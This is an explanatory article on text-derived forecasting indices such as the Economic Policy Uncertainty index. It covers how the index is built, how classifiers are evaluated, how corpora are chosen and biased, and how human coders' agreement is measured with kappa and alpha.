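# Text-derived indices in forecasting, from newspaper counts to the Economic Policy Uncertainty index

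## What a text-derived index is and how forecasters use it

A text-derived index is a series of numbers, one for each day, month or quarter, that a researcher computes from a collection of documents, called a corpus. The corpus might hold newspaper articles, transcripts of the calls in which companies discuss their results with investors, or a central bank's reports on business conditions. Each number usually stands for something that no official statistic records directly, such as how uncertain people are about government policy or how gloomy the business news has become. Forecasters add the series to the models they use to predict output, employment, share prices or armed conflict, hoping that the text contains information their other data lack.

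The best-known example is the Economic Policy Uncertainty (EPU) index. Baker, Bloom and Davis built it, in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), from the share of articles in ten large US newspapers that contain words about the economy, about policy and about uncertainty. Bloomberg, Reuters and other data vendors now supply it to banks, hedge funds and companies.

### One article's way into a forecast

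In the summer of 2011, when Congress and the White House were fighting over the federal debt ceiling, a newspaper article might have reported that uncertainty over whether Congress would raise the limit was hurting the economy. A researcher building the EPU index would count this article because it contains "uncertainty", "Congress" and "economy", one word from each of the three groups. The researcher would not count an article about the same dispute that never mentions the economy.

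Then comes the count. Say the newspaper printed 5,000 articles that month and 20 of them passed the test. Newspapers grow and shrink, so the researcher divides 20 by 5,000 and gets 0.4 percent. That figure still needs a scale. If the paper's average share over some base period was 0.2 percent, and the researcher sets that average to 100, the month scores 200. (Baker and colleagues do this for ten papers at once, first evening out how widely each one swings.)

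A forecaster predicting next quarter's industrial production adds the index value of 200 to a model that already includes past production and interest rates. The article on the debt ceiling makes up one twentieth of that month's count, and the index includes no other information from it.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In their survey *Text as Data*, Gentzkow, Kelly and Taddy (2019) point out that a vocabulary of only a thousand words allows roughly as many different thirty-word messages as there are atoms in the universe. No statistical method can work directly with that many possibilities, so researchers reduce the text to a table of counts, use the table to estimate the quantity they care about, and put the estimate into their analysis.

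### The construct and the classifier

The construct is the unobserved thing a researcher wants the index to measure. For Baker and colleagues, it is uncertainty about who will make economic policy, what they will do and when, and what the economic effects will be. This definition excludes much political turmoil. They found more than 8,000 articles on the partial government shutdowns of late 1995 and early 1996, but fewer than 2 percent mentioned uncertainty, and the EPU index has no large spike in that period. The lack of a spike may well be correct for an index of policy uncertainty, though it would be a flaw in an index of political turmoil.

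A classifier is any rule or model that decides whether a document counts, such as the three-word test. A language model that gives each article a score between 0 and 1 becomes a classifier once the researcher picks a threshold. An article scoring 0.6 counts at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Researchers evaluate a classifier by comparing its decisions with those of coders, who read the documents and label them by written rules.

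Suppose coders read 1,000 articles and accept 100 as being about policy uncertainty. The classifier selects 98 articles, of which the coders accepted 80 and rejected 18.

- Recall is the share of the coders' articles that the classifier finds, here 80 out of 100, or 80 percent.
- Precision is the share of the classifier's articles that the coders also accept, here 80 out of 98, or 82 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share of rejected articles that the classifier selects anyway, here 18 out of 900, or 2 percent.

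Even a 2 percent false positive rate can make most of a classifier's matches wrong when relevant articles are rare. When the same classifier processes a whole newspaper in which only 5 in 1,000 articles are relevant, it finds 4 of them but also wrongly flags about 20 of the other 995. Its precision falls from 82 percent to 17 percent, although its error rates are unchanged.

Keyword rules tend to miss relevant articles. Keith, O'Connor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty*, give the example of a report that "it remains unclear" whether the government will introduce incentives for small firms to hire. A coder would accept it, but the EPU rule misses it because "unclear" is not on its keyword list. Hartley (2025), in *Narratives to Numbers*, ran the rule on about 10,000 articles labelled by Baker and colleagues' coders, and it found 45 percent of those the coders had accepted.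 The best language model Hartley trained on those labels found 82 percent of the accepted articles in a set held out from training.

### The forecasting equation

The simplest way to use an index $s$ in a forecast is a linear equation:

$$y_{t+h} = \alpha + \rho\, y_t + \beta' x_t + \gamma\, s_t + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, for instance GDP growth, and $h$ is the number of periods ahead. The forecast depends on the outcome's latest value $y_t$, on other predictors $x_t$ such as interest rates or business surveys, and on the text index $s_t$. Variables that a forecaster adds to help predict the outcome are called covariates. The forecaster estimates $\alpha$, $\rho$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from past data, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the outcome that the equation doesn't explain.

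The coefficient $\gamma$ is how much the forecast rises when the index is one unit higher and everything else in the equation stays the same. Its size depends on the index's scale, so a $\gamma$ for an index that averages 100 will look much smaller than one for a score that runs from −1 to 1. It is also not a causal effect, since newspapers may write about uncertainty because business is already slowing.

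The Beige Book, published eight times a year, is the Federal Reserve's summary of what its business contacts around the United States report. *Do Anecdotes Matter?* (Du, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2026) scores its tone and relates the score to GDP growth in the same quarter. When the only other covariate was the previous quarter's growth, a score one unit higher was associated with annualised growth about 3.4 percentage points higher. Adding the gap between long and short interest rates, an index of news sentiment and a survey of professional forecasters reduced this to 2.5 points. For growth one quarter ahead, the same additions reduced the estimate from 2.7 to 1.5, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. So $\gamma$ measures what the text adds to the other covariates, and it shrinks when they already contain the same information.

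The benchmark model is the same equation without the text index. The choice of benchmark matters because almost any index looks useful against a weak one. *Forecasting GDP in Europe with Textual Data* (2024) compares a model containing selected economic indicators and confidence surveys with a second model that adds only a measure of news sentiment.

The comparison also has to be an out-of-sample test, in which each forecast uses only data from before the period it covers. To forecast the first quarter of 2015, the forecaster estimates both models on data up to the end of 2014, records the two errors, then moves on one quarter and repeats. This is necessary because adding a covariate to a linear equation fitted by least squares can never worsen the fit to past data, even if the covariate is pure noise, but it can easily worsen real forecasts.

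Forecasters usually compare models by their mean squared forecast error, the average of the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes. If the benchmark misses growth by 1 point in one quarter and by 2 in the next, its error is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5. If the model with the index misses by 1 point both times, its error is 1, and the ratio of its error to the benchmark's is 0.4. Real gains are much smaller. Du and colleagues compared the square roots of these errors for quarters since 2020 and got ratios between about 0.80 and 0.99, most of them too uncertain to distinguish from no gain.

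When $h$ is zero, the forecast is a nowcast, an estimate of the current period made before the official figure comes out. The previous period's outcome then replaces $y_t$, which nobody knows yet. For example, in late March a nowcaster estimates GDP growth for January to March.

### Why use text at all?

Forecasters use text-derived indices mostly because documents are available sooner than official figures. Balke and Petersen (1998), in *How Well Does the Beige Book Reflect Economic Activity?*, note that the first estimate of US GDP arrives about a month after the quarter ends, and that statisticians may still be revising it years later. By contrast, within hours of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Italian shoemaker Geox held its quarterly call with investors, who asked about embargoes, supply chains and payments between banks. Hassan, Hollander and colleagues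 (2025), in *Text as Data in Economic Analysis*, use this example to show that transcripts of such worries are available almost at once, while accounting and survey data take months.

Unlike official statistics, old text is also not revised later. In *How Well Does Uncertainty Forecast Economic Activity?*, Xu and Rogers (2025) found that uncertainty measures computed from official statistics forecast relatively well in their final form. When rebuilt from the data available at the time, they did only about as well as measures like the EPU index. Xu and Rogers relate this drop to later revisions of the data. Text indices are not entirely free of such problems, however. Baker and colleagues caution that newspapers enter and leave the archive behind their daily index, which may distort its long-run movements.

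Archives also go back a long way. Baker and colleagues extended their US index to 1900, and Hartley used some 360 million digitised articles to build a monthly one that starts in 1800. Text also covers things that no survey asked about. Hassan and colleagues measure a company's "Brexit risk" as the share of sentences in its earnings call that mention both Brexit and a word for risk. The same method recovers what firms expected before the US tax cuts of 2017, whereas a survey taken today would have to rely on memory. The Federal Reserve makes a similar case for the Beige Book, suggesting that qualitative reports can identify trends not yet apparent in the data. *The Beige Book's Value for Forecasting Recessions* (Burke and Nelson, 2025) starts from that description.

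Economists have traditionally distrusted this sort of evidence because people risk less by saying something than by acting on it. Hassan and colleagues reply that executives on an earnings call face legal penalties for misleading statements and analysts who will challenge them. That seems right for earnings calls, though four of the six authors co-founded a company that provides tools for analysing them. The argument is much weaker for newspaper articles, where nobody faces comparable consequences for exaggerating.

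### From hand scores to language models

The idea predates computers. Gentzkow and colleagues trace it to Alfred Cowles, who in 1933 sorted editorials by a long-serving Wall Street Journal editor into "bullish", "bearish" and "doubtful" and used the labels to predict share prices. Trading on the editorials would have earned 3.5 percentage points a year less than holding the shares.

Balke and Petersen did something similar for the Beige Book, with more precautions. Each of them read every issue from July 1983 to January 1997 and scored it from −2 to 2, typically giving "moderate" growth 0.5. Because both knew how the economy had fared, they whited out the years and read the issues in random order. Their scores correlated at about 0.75 on average, so they judged the same text somewhat differently even with an agreed scale.

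Counting words takes far less work. The Economist kept an informal "R-word index", the number of stories per quarter in two American newspapers that used the word "recession". *The Economist's "R-Word Index"* (Naked Capitalism, 2008) quotes the magazine crediting the index with pinpointing the start of the recessions of 1981, 1990 and 2001. *Recession Rumblings* (Kliesen, 2007) tracked a similar count and judged that, despite a jump in March 2007, it still fitted an expanding economy. The economy was still expanding at the time, and the recession began in December. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2020) later built a daily version going back to 1970, dividing the number of articles about a US slowdown by the number of all articles published in the US.

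Finance researchers used more elaborate counting methods. Gentzkow and colleagues describe a 2007 study in which Paul Tetlock used a dictionary that sorts words into 77 categories to analyze a daily Wall Street Journal column, then combined the results into one "pessimism" score. High pessimism predicted lower share prices the next day, and the dip reversed within a week. In 2004, Werner Antweiler and Murray Frank labelled 1,000 messages from stock market forums by hand and trained a statistical model to label the other 1.5 million.

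The EPU index combined these two lines of work. Its monthly values come from a plain word count, but Baker and colleagues used 12,009 articles that student coders had read to choose the policy words and check the result.

Ash and Hansen, in a survey of text methods in economics, say that transformers, neural networks that can pick up meaning from context, have revolutionised the field since 2019. Du and colleagues used one of these, FinBERT, to score the Beige Book, which Balke and Petersen had scored by hand. *Beyond Keywords* (Trust, 2026) uses several large language models to label articles, with instructions modelled on Baker and colleagues' guide for coders, then pools their answers. It uses human labels only to check the result. Yet Hartley points out that keyword counts are still the standard method in research on policy uncertainty.

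### Measuring well and predicting well

Testing whether an index measures its construct takes different evidence from testing whether it improves a forecast. To test measurement, researchers mainly check how well the index agrees with human coders. Baker and colleagues built a second index from their coders' labels and found that its quarterly values from 1985 to 2012 had a correlation of 0.86 with the keyword version. Part of that agreement comes from the method, because they multiplied both series by the same computer-generated share of articles mentioning the economy and uncertainty. Hartley compared monthly series for 2006 to 2012 and found correlations of only 0.24 for the keyword rule and 0.70 or more for the language models. The periods and methods differ, so the two results don't contradict each other outright, but 0.86 looks like a generous estimate.

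None of this shows whether the index forecasts anything. Rogers and Xu (2019), in *How Well Does Economic Uncertainty Forecast Economic Activity?*, called that question "surprisingly under-researched" given the uncertainty indices' influence. An index can measure its construct perfectly and still not improve a forecast, either because the construct has no bearing on the outcome or because the benchmark already contains the same information. The subtitle of the Minneapolis Fed's *The Federal Reserve's Beige Book*, "a better mirror than crystal ball", describes such a case.

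Google Flu Trends estimated flu rates from the 45 search terms that best tracked past outbreaks, and for a while it gave accurate estimates one to two weeks before the official reports. Its engineers did not need to know why a given term worked. But Gentzkow and colleagues recount that its estimates later became less accurate than simply extrapolating from earlier official figures, perhaps because people had changed how they searched.

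Better measurement can remove a relationship that a forecaster relies on. Hartley compared monthly US share returns from 1900 to 1950 with changes in the published EPU index and found that returns were lower in months when the index rose. That link disappeared with the language-model indices, which agree better with coders, and a rise in those indices was instead followed by higher returns a month later. The indices used different newspaper archives, which may explain part of the difference. But when Hartley kept only the articles with a negative tone, the original link reappeared at all but the strictest threshold. The coders had accepted many calm, routine policy articles that had little to do with that month's share prices, and the better classifier included them too.

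## Choosing the documents

An index can only count what somebody chose to write, so choosing a corpus means choosing a group of writers with their own readers, deadlines and reasons to raise some subjects and avoid others. A researcher can replace a poor classifier and run the new one on the same articles, but no classifier can count an article that an editor decided not to print.

### What the main sources offer

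| Source | Writers and readers | How often | What may tilt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | Journalists, for the public or for business readers | Daily | Conflict and bad news attract readers |
| Newswires | Agency reporters, for traders and other newsrooms | All day | Repeated updates can turn one event into many documents |
| Beige Book | Federal Reserve staff, for policymakers and the public | Eight times a year | The Fed has little reason to air doubts about its own policy |
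| Central bank minutes | Central bank staff, for markets and the public | After each policy meeting | Officials know that investors will react to the wording |
| Company filings | Companies and their lawyers, for investors and regulators | Quarterly or yearly | Disclosing a risk helps protect against lawsuits, so lists of risks grow |
| Earnings calls | Executives answering analysts' questions | Quarterly | Executives want to reassure investors, within legal limits |
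| Country reports | Analysts at a research company, for its clients | Quarterly or monthly | Editors keep each report in line with a house view |

Baker and colleagues tried two of these sources alongside their newspapers. For one, they counted words beginning with "uncertain" in each Beige Book and read every passage to see whether it concerned policy. The quarterly result had a correlation of only 0.54 with the EPU index. Some of the gap arises because the Beige Book is published by the Federal Reserve, which sets monetary policy. The Beige Book almost never discusses uncertainty about that policy, while newspapers often do. The Beige Book series also barely moved at the start of the financial crisis and began to rise only in the second half of 2009, whereas the newspaper index jumped in late 2008.

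The other source was the annual report, called a 10-K, that listed US companies file with the securities regulator. Since fiscal year 2005, the report has had to include a section on risk factors. These sections have grown steadily longer, so a raw count of sentences about policy would rise even if companies were no more worried than before. Baker and colleagues divided this count by the total number of sentences and still found a strong rise after 2009. Because companies file the report only once a year, it is better for comparing companies than for forecasting next month's output.

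Newspaper indices mostly cover advanced economies and often start only in the 1990s, which is another problem for forecasters who need data on many countries. In *The World Uncertainty Index*, Ahir, Bloom and Furceri (2022) instead used country reports from the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a company that sells political and economic analysis. Their index is the number of times "uncertain", "uncertainty" or "uncertainties" appears per thousand words. It covers 143 countries, with data going back to 1952 for some of them.

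An expert in the field drafts each EIU report. A country specialist at headquarters then adds to it, standardises its structure and checks that it agrees with the EIU's global and regional views. Finally, a senior colleague and a sub-editor review it. This process makes the scores for Nigeria and Norway more comparable than scores based on each country's local newspapers would be. But a mistaken view at headquarters can enter many countries' scores in the same quarter, which matters to anyone using the index to study how uncertainty spreads across borders.

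The index is also noisy, as Ahir and colleagues acknowledge, because it draws on only one report per country per quarter. The EIU moved to monthly reports for larger countries in 2008, and since the end of 2020 the index has averaged all three reports in a quarter for those countries. Their scores should therefore vary less from that date, regardless of world events. The country charts that Ahir, Bloom and Furceri (2026) published in *Supplementary Material (S1) for The World Uncertainty Index* show a weighted three-quarter moving average, which reduces the noise but spreads a one-quarter spike over several quarters.

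### From events to print to index

Keith and colleagues write the path from the world to the index as two steps:

$$u = f_U\big(f_X(u^*)\big)$$

Here $u^*$ is the construct, the real uncertainty about policy. The function $f_X$ is everything journalists and editors do to turn it into articles, including which sources they can reach and which topics they run. The function $f_U$ is the researcher's method of turning the articles into the index value $u$. Keith and colleagues complain that Baker and colleagues largely ignore $f_X$, apart from a check on political bias. The complaint also applies to much later work, because a better classifier improves only $f_U$.

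Newspapers in different countries can cover the same event very differently. The European Central Bank gives the same message to the whole euro area, but Piller (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, found in 79,000 newspaper articles that German media frequently tie it to inflation, while Spanish and Italian media focus more on economic developments. An index of inflation worries built from German papers would react to a press conference that hardly affected one built from Spanish papers.

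Editors also prefer stories about rising uncertainty to stories about falling uncertainty. Of the articles that Baker and colleagues' coders accepted as about policy uncertainty, only 5 percent were mainly about an actual or expected decline in it. So the EPU index falls mostly because newspapers stop writing about a dispute, which may happen some time after the dispute is settled or while it is still going on. The few articles that report a decline raise the index if they contain the required keywords, because the rule cannot subtract them.

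Another 32 percent of the accepted articles mentioned policy in other countries, often alongside domestic policy. Including them is reasonable, since a foreign tariff can worry an American exporter as much as a domestic tax. But the US index therefore does not measure only uncertainty about US policy, and two countries' indices may rise together because their newspapers are covering the same foreign story.

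A big enough event can also crowd out other news. In April 2010 a plane crash near Smolensk killed Poland's president, the governor of its central bank and much of the senior state leadership. Landowska, Kłopotek and Zhang (2026), in *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland*, found that their index was slightly below its recent average that month. They count this as a success because it shows that the index does not simply follow heavy news coverage. The example is debatable, since the index is meant to capture uncertainty about who will make economic policy, and the sudden death of a central bank governor would seem to qualify. The index may have been low because nobody expected policy to change. But it may also have been low because the crash filled so many pages that editors ran fewer stories about the economy, which would not mean that uncertainty was low.

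Newspaper coverage that distorts the level of uncertainty can still be useful for forecasting. Keith and colleagues point out that people act on the uncertainty they perceive. If newspapers exaggerate a budget dispute and companies put off hiring as a result, an index of what the newspapers printed may predict employment better than a perfect measure of $u^*$ would. This argument works only if the decision-makers read those newspapers or similar ones.

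### Political slant

Baker and colleagues checked whether political bias leads newspapers to play up uncertainty when the party they oppose is in power. They ranked their ten papers with an existing index of slant, which measures how often a paper uses phrases that one party prefers in Congress, such as the Republicans' "death tax" or the Democrats' "estate tax". They then built one EPU index from the five most Republican papers and another from the five most Democratic. The two indices had a correlation of 0.92.

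If partisan exaggeration were a large part of the index, the two versions would diverge whenever the presidency changed parties. Their correlation of 0.92 suggests that it is not a large part, but the correlation would not reveal a bias that all ten papers share. American newspapers might all have become more alarmed over the decades, or more interested in Washington, which would have raised both versions. Papers that print the same news agency reports will also agree, whether or not the reports are right.

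Landowska and colleagues ran a more demanding test on Poland's consistently liberal *Gazeta Wyborcza* and consistently conservative *Gazeta Polska Codziennie*. The two papers' series correlated at 0.66 in levels but only 0.07 in month-to-month changes. Even the best-matched pair in the study, two business papers, reached only 0.34 in changes, so most of the disagreement is probably noise from relying on single newspapers. Baker and colleagues' groups of five newspapers average out much of that noise, and their correlation of 0.92 is for levels, where a shared trend also raises it.

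Landowska and colleagues then tested whether each paper's distance from the other papers changed with the party in government. The conservative paper printed relatively less about uncertainty while the conservative Law and Justice party governed, as the slant hypothesis predicts, although the evidence was weak. Contrary to the prediction, the liberal paper also printed relatively less in those years. The pooled effect was close to zero, partly because a shift in the predicted direction and a shift against it cancel out.

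The published Polish index is less robust to leaving out both papers than its authors suggest. They call it "materially unchanged", with a correlation of 0.80 between monthly changes in the two versions. But the versions differ by 88 points in at least one month, on a scale where the average is 100.

### One newspaper for China

Baker and colleagues' EPU indices for other countries use far fewer newspapers than the American one. They use seven for India, six each for Canada and South Korea, and two each for France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United Kingdom. Because of censorship, they use only one each for Russia and China. For China they chose the South China Morning Post (SCMP), Hong Kong's leading English-language newspaper. Because the SCMP also covers Hong Kong and the rest of the world, Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2013), in *Economic Policy Uncertainty In China*, required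 each article to contain "China" or "Chinese" as well as the usual words.

*Visibility graph analysis of economy policy uncertainty indices* (2020) reports that this index ranged from about 9 to 695 up to November 2018, and concludes that policy uncertainty was higher and more volatile in China than in the United States. Neither conclusion is reliable, because a series from one newspaper will vary more than an average of ten even if the underlying uncertainty is identical, and researchers set each country's index to average 100 over its own base period, so comparing levels does not reveal which country had more uncertainty.

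Mainland newspapers are the obvious alternative. Davis, Liu and Sheng (2019), in *Economic Policy Uncertainty in China Since 1949*, built an index from two of them, the Renmin Daily and the Guangming Daily, which they describe as government mouthpieces. From 1995 on, its correlation with the SCMP index is 0.83. The two diverged in 2009, when the mainland index surged again and the SCMP index stayed low. Davis and colleagues suggest that the mainland papers may reflect policymakers' own uncertainty, while the SCMP gives more of an outsider's view. If so, the two indices measure different things, and neither is simply better.

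The mainland papers are much less useful for earlier periods. Even upheavals as great as the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution leave little trace in the index. Before 2000, fewer than 1 percent of the two papers' articles about the economy contained a word for uncertainty. Since 2000, almost all the spikes have coincided with events abroad, which makes the index sensitive to how much foreign news the papers carry. KU News' *Official newspaper of China has notably reduced foreign news coverage* describes a study finding that the Renmin Daily (People's Daily) has cut such coverage under Xi Jinping. The index still reached record levels during the trade conflict of 2017 and 2018, but a less prominent foreign dispute might now go unrecorded.

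Wadud (2026), in *How Media Shape Policy Uncertainty*, compared the persistence of a mainland index and the SCMP index, meaning how much of one month's value carries over into the next. Wadud let persistence change over time and found it lower and more volatile in the mainland index, higher and more stable in the SCMP one. The difference matters for forecasts. If 90 percent of a spike carries over each month, more than half of it remains after six months. If only 50 percent does, less than 2 percent remains. (These percentages are illustrations, not Wadud's estimates.)

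Wadud attributes the gap to state control of the media. That is plausible, given what the mainland papers left out in earlier decades. But the two indices also differ in language, readership and number of newspapers, and random noise alone lowers measured persistence. The safer conclusion is that a forecaster's estimate of how long Chinese uncertainty lasts can change with the choice of newspapers.

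The choice also affects the global index, which averages national EPU indices weighted by GDP. Cloud Y (2019), in *Why the Global Economic Policy Uncertainty Index May Mislead*, reported a warning from the economist Byron Tsang, when the global index was near a record, that China has a very large weight even though its number comes from one newspaper. If that weight were one fifth, a rise in the Chinese index from 100 to 600 would add 100 points to the global index even if no other country's index changed. A new editor or owner at the SCMP could therefore move the global index without any change in actual uncertainty. When the technology company Alibaba bought the paper, some observers worried about its coverage of the mainland. Davis and colleagues reply that the index rose sharply afterwards. This rules out a collapse in coverage, but the index might have risen further without the purchase.

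### Newspapers that enter and leave

The index can move because the set of newspapers changes, even when every newspaper keeps the same reporting habits. If two papers each devote 0.5 percent of their articles to policy uncertainty, adding a business paper that devotes 2 percent doubles the average to 1 percent, even though policy uncertainty itself has not changed.

The daily EPU index is exposed to this problem. Ten newspapers print too few matching articles in a day, so Baker and colleagues use NewsBank, a database of around 1,500 US newspapers whose coverage has expanded greatly over time. Averaged by month, the daily index has a correlation of 0.85 with the ten-paper index. Economists still use it to follow current events. *Policy Uncertainty* (Chinn, 2026), for instance, charted it up to the previous day. That use is fairly safe because few papers join or leave the database within a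 few weeks, but comparing this year's level with that of the 1980s is much riskier.

Landowska and colleagues had two newspapers for Poland from 2000, four from 2009, five from 2011 and six from 2014. To splice the segments together, they computed the index with both the smaller and the larger set of newspapers over the months when both exist, then adjusted the earlier segment to match the level and the size of the swings in the later one. They dropped a seventh title, *Gazeta Podatkowa*, because adding it caused a break that had nothing to do with uncertainty.

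How the series are spliced can change the index's history. Baker and colleagues' method matches the levels by adding a constant. In Poland this produced negative values in three months, which are impossible for a share of articles. It also reduced the rise during the 2008–09 financial crisis to 45 points, compared with 72 in the two papers that were available throughout. Multiplying by a ratio instead removed the negative values and brought the rise back to 67 points. Both methods assume that the relationship between the papers in the later years also held in the earlier ones, which nobody can check. Starting the index in 2014, when all six papers are available, avoids this assumption but gives a shorter history.

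### Checks before settling on a source

- Find out what the archive allows. For some foreign papers, Baker and colleagues could not get a count of all articles, so they divided by the number containing the word "today". In the United States they had full text for only eight of their ten papers, so their coders never checked the other two.
- Plot the number of documents from each source in each month, and compare any gaps with the printed editions. Davis and colleagues suspect that missing articles in an online archive explain why another mainland Chinese index stayed low in 2017 and 2018 while theirs hit a record.
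- Rebuild the index without each source in turn. Removing *Rzeczpospolita*, the Polish paper with the longest archive, moved the index by up to 140 points.
- List changes of owner, editor, format and press law before looking at the index, then see whether it jumps or becomes smoother on those dates.
- Write down in advance which past events should raise the index and which should not. Otherwise it is easy to find a story for every spike.
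- Ask whether the writers or their readers have any connection with the outcome. A newspaper for foreign investors may help predict capital flows and be of little use for predicting household spending.

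## Coding by human readers and measuring their agreement

After choosing a corpus, a researcher needs people, called coders, to read and label some of it. Researchers treat these labels as correct when they pick keywords, train models and calculate precision and recall. If the coders make many mistakes, a good classifier will look worse than it is, and a model trained on their labels may repeat the mistakes.

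Baker and colleagues documented the human coding for the EPU index unusually well. They spent six months planning what they call an audit and 18 months running it. Teams of University of Chicago students read 12,009 articles published between 1900 and 2012.

### From a definition to a rulebook

"Uncertainty about economic policy" is too vague for two students to apply in the same way. Baker and colleagues therefore began by reading a few hundred articles themselves, usually 50 at a time, and comparing notes until they could write criteria and a first guide. They then ran a pilot with a team of research assistants. Together they coded 2,000 articles, assigning about a fifth to more than one reader, and met weekly to find weaknesses in the guide. The revised guide has 65 pages. Keith and colleagues report that 17 of them cover "hard calls".

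Under the guide, remarks about uncertain tax revenues are enough for a yes "if the article attributes uncertainty about tax revenues partly or entirely to" uncertainty about policy choices, but not if it attributes the uncertainty only to economic conditions. For example, a report that revenue is hard to predict because Congress may extend a tax cut counts, but not one that attributes the difficulty only to the unknown length of the recession.

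This follows from a more general rule that the article must connect policy to economic uncertainty. Coders reject an article that discusses the two in separate parts without linking them. A keyword search can't apply this rule, since it only detects that the words occur somewhere in the article. Coders do accept an article that deals with policy uncertainty "even if only to a limited extent", so a long report with one relevant paragraph counts as much as an editorial entirely about policy uncertainty.

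Other researchers could reasonably choose different coding rules. Their coders might agree with each other just as often and still produce a different index, so high agreement does not prove that the rules capture the intended concept.

The coders also recorded the kind of policy uncertainty each accepted article discussed. About 68 percent discussed which policies the government would adopt or when, 47 percent discussed the economic effects of policy, and 10 percent discussed who would make the decisions. (An article could fall into several groups.) The last share triples in presidential election years, so an index value of 150 reflects a slightly different mix of concerns in an election year than in other years.

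### Training, random order and double coding

Each new coder studied the guide, coded at least 100 practice articles from outside the sample, went over the results in a one-on-one meeting, and did more practice if necessary. The teams then met weekly with Baker and colleagues to discuss hard cases and differences between coders. The meetings probably made the labels more consistent, but they also make the audit harder to repeat, because people who talk every week pick up shared habits that aren't written in the guide.

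Baker and colleagues drew articles at random for each newspaper and month, with larger samples for 1985 to 2011 and for some important earlier years. They put the articles in random order because coders change as they gain experience. Some coders are also stricter than others. Keith and colleagues list 14 coders, eight of whom supplied more than 1,000 labels each. Of these eight, the strictest answered yes 35 percent of the time and the most lenient 46 percent. If the strictest had read all the articles from the 1990s and the most lenient all those from the 2000s, an index built from their labels would have risen by about 30 percent even if the newspapers had not changed. In a random order, such differences mostly add noise.

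Baker and colleagues assigned a random sample of about a quarter of the articles to more than one coder, which let them monitor quality and gave the coders a reason to be careful. Researchers who do the same should calculate agreement from the labels from before any discussion, since discussion can produce full agreement even between coders who first disagreed on every article.

Researchers need a rule for articles on which coders disagree. When Keith and colleagues tested a model on labels from the human audit of the Economic Policy Uncertainty index, they used the majority label and broke ties at random. Of the 2,150 articles with more than one coder, 2,053 had exactly two, so almost every disagreement was a tie and got a random label. Having a third coder break ties would be less arbitrary, while recording these articles as half a yes would keep the disagreement in the data.

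### The articles nobody read

The student coders read only articles that already contained a word for the economy and a word for uncertainty. Baker and colleagues chose this restriction because they had decided the audit would be most useful for choosing the policy words, and because only 0.5 percent of the articles in their ten newspapers met both conditions. With a random sample of all articles, the students would have spent nearly all their time on unrelated subjects such as sport and crime.

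Coders read only articles that contain both economy and uncertainty words, so the audit can't show what those words miss. Out of 100,000 newspaper articles, about 500 meet both conditions. If coders accept 42 percent of these, the share of yes labels in the audit data, that makes 210. If 2 in every 1,000 of the remaining 99,500 articles are also about policy uncertainty but use other words, such as "unclear", the audit misses another 199, almost as many as the coders accepted.

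Hartley found that the EPU rule catches 45 percent of the articles coders accepted. The rule must catch a smaller share of all relevant articles, because these include articles without the required words.

Checking the unread articles at random would be slow, because in this example a coder would find two relevant ones per 1,000. It is faster to sample near misses, such as articles with economy and policy words but no "uncertain" or "uncertainty", and weight the results by how common such articles are. This probably covers the largest gap, but it still misses articles that lack the economy words.

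### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of articles to which two coders give the same label. With more than two coders, researchers usually calculate it over all pairs of labels on the same article and call it pairwise agreement. It can be badly misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. In this invented example, two coders read 100 articles on a common topic and 100 on a rare one:

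| | Common topic | Rare topic |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer yes | 33 | 0 |
| Only the first answers yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second answers yes | 10 | 10 |
| Both answer no | 47 | 80 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 51% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | −0.11 |

On the rare topic, the coders never agree that an article is relevant, but they still reach 80 percent agreement because both answer no for almost every article.

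Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that the coders would reach if each handed out the same number of yeses at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

On the common topic, each coder answers yes to 43 articles out of 100. By chance, both would answer yes to 0.43 × 0.43 = 18.5 percent of articles and no to 0.57 × 0.57 = 32.5 percent, for a total of 51 percent. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.59, so the coders achieved 59 percent of the possible improvement over chance. On the rare topic, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82 percent, so the coders agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

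Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how often two labels on the same article differ, and $D_e$ is how often two labels drawn at random from all the labels would differ. The common topic has 200 labels, 86 yes and 114 no. Two labels drawn at random from these 200 differ with probability 2 × 86 × 114 / (200 × 199) = 0.49. Since the coders differ on 20 percent of the articles, alpha is 1 − 0.20 / 0.49 = 0.59.

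The two statistics are almost identical here, but alpha suits a large project better. Kappa in its basic form requires the same two coders to read every article, while alpha allows any number of coders to read different selections. Alpha also works for numerical scores if the researcher measures disagreement as the squared difference between two scores.

Keith and colleagues calculated both pairwise agreement and alpha for the EPU audit. Only 2,150 of the 13,797 documents in the audit data, or 16 percent, had more than one coder. On those, pairwise agreement was 0.80 and alpha was 0.60, which they call moderate. (Coders answered yes 43 percent of the time, so the common topic in the table closely resembles the real audit.)

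The 16 percent is hard to reconcile with Baker and colleagues' figure of about a quarter. The data contain more documents than the 12,009 in the published audit, perhaps because they include articles from earlier stages. Even if all 2,150 belonged to the published audit, they would make up only 18 percent of it.

A pairwise agreement of 0.80 gives a rough idea of how many labels are wrong. If every article has one correct label, which is doubtful, and each coder independently gets it wrong with probability $e$, two coders disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$. Setting this equal to 0.20 gives an $e$ of about 0.11. Even a perfect classifier would then match a single coder's labels only 89 percent of the time, and most of the audit's articles have a label from only one coder.

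### Ambiguous articles or careless coders?

Coders may disagree because one of them read carelessly or because the article can be read both ways. Better training and more checking reduce careless errors, but they can't make an ambiguous article clear.

Keith and colleagues tested this by having ten new coders, a mix of professional analysts and PhD students, recode 37 of the audit's articles. The original coders had agreed on 19 of these articles and disagreed on 18. The new coders supplied 193 labels, about five per article. They worked from instructions much shorter than the original guide and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

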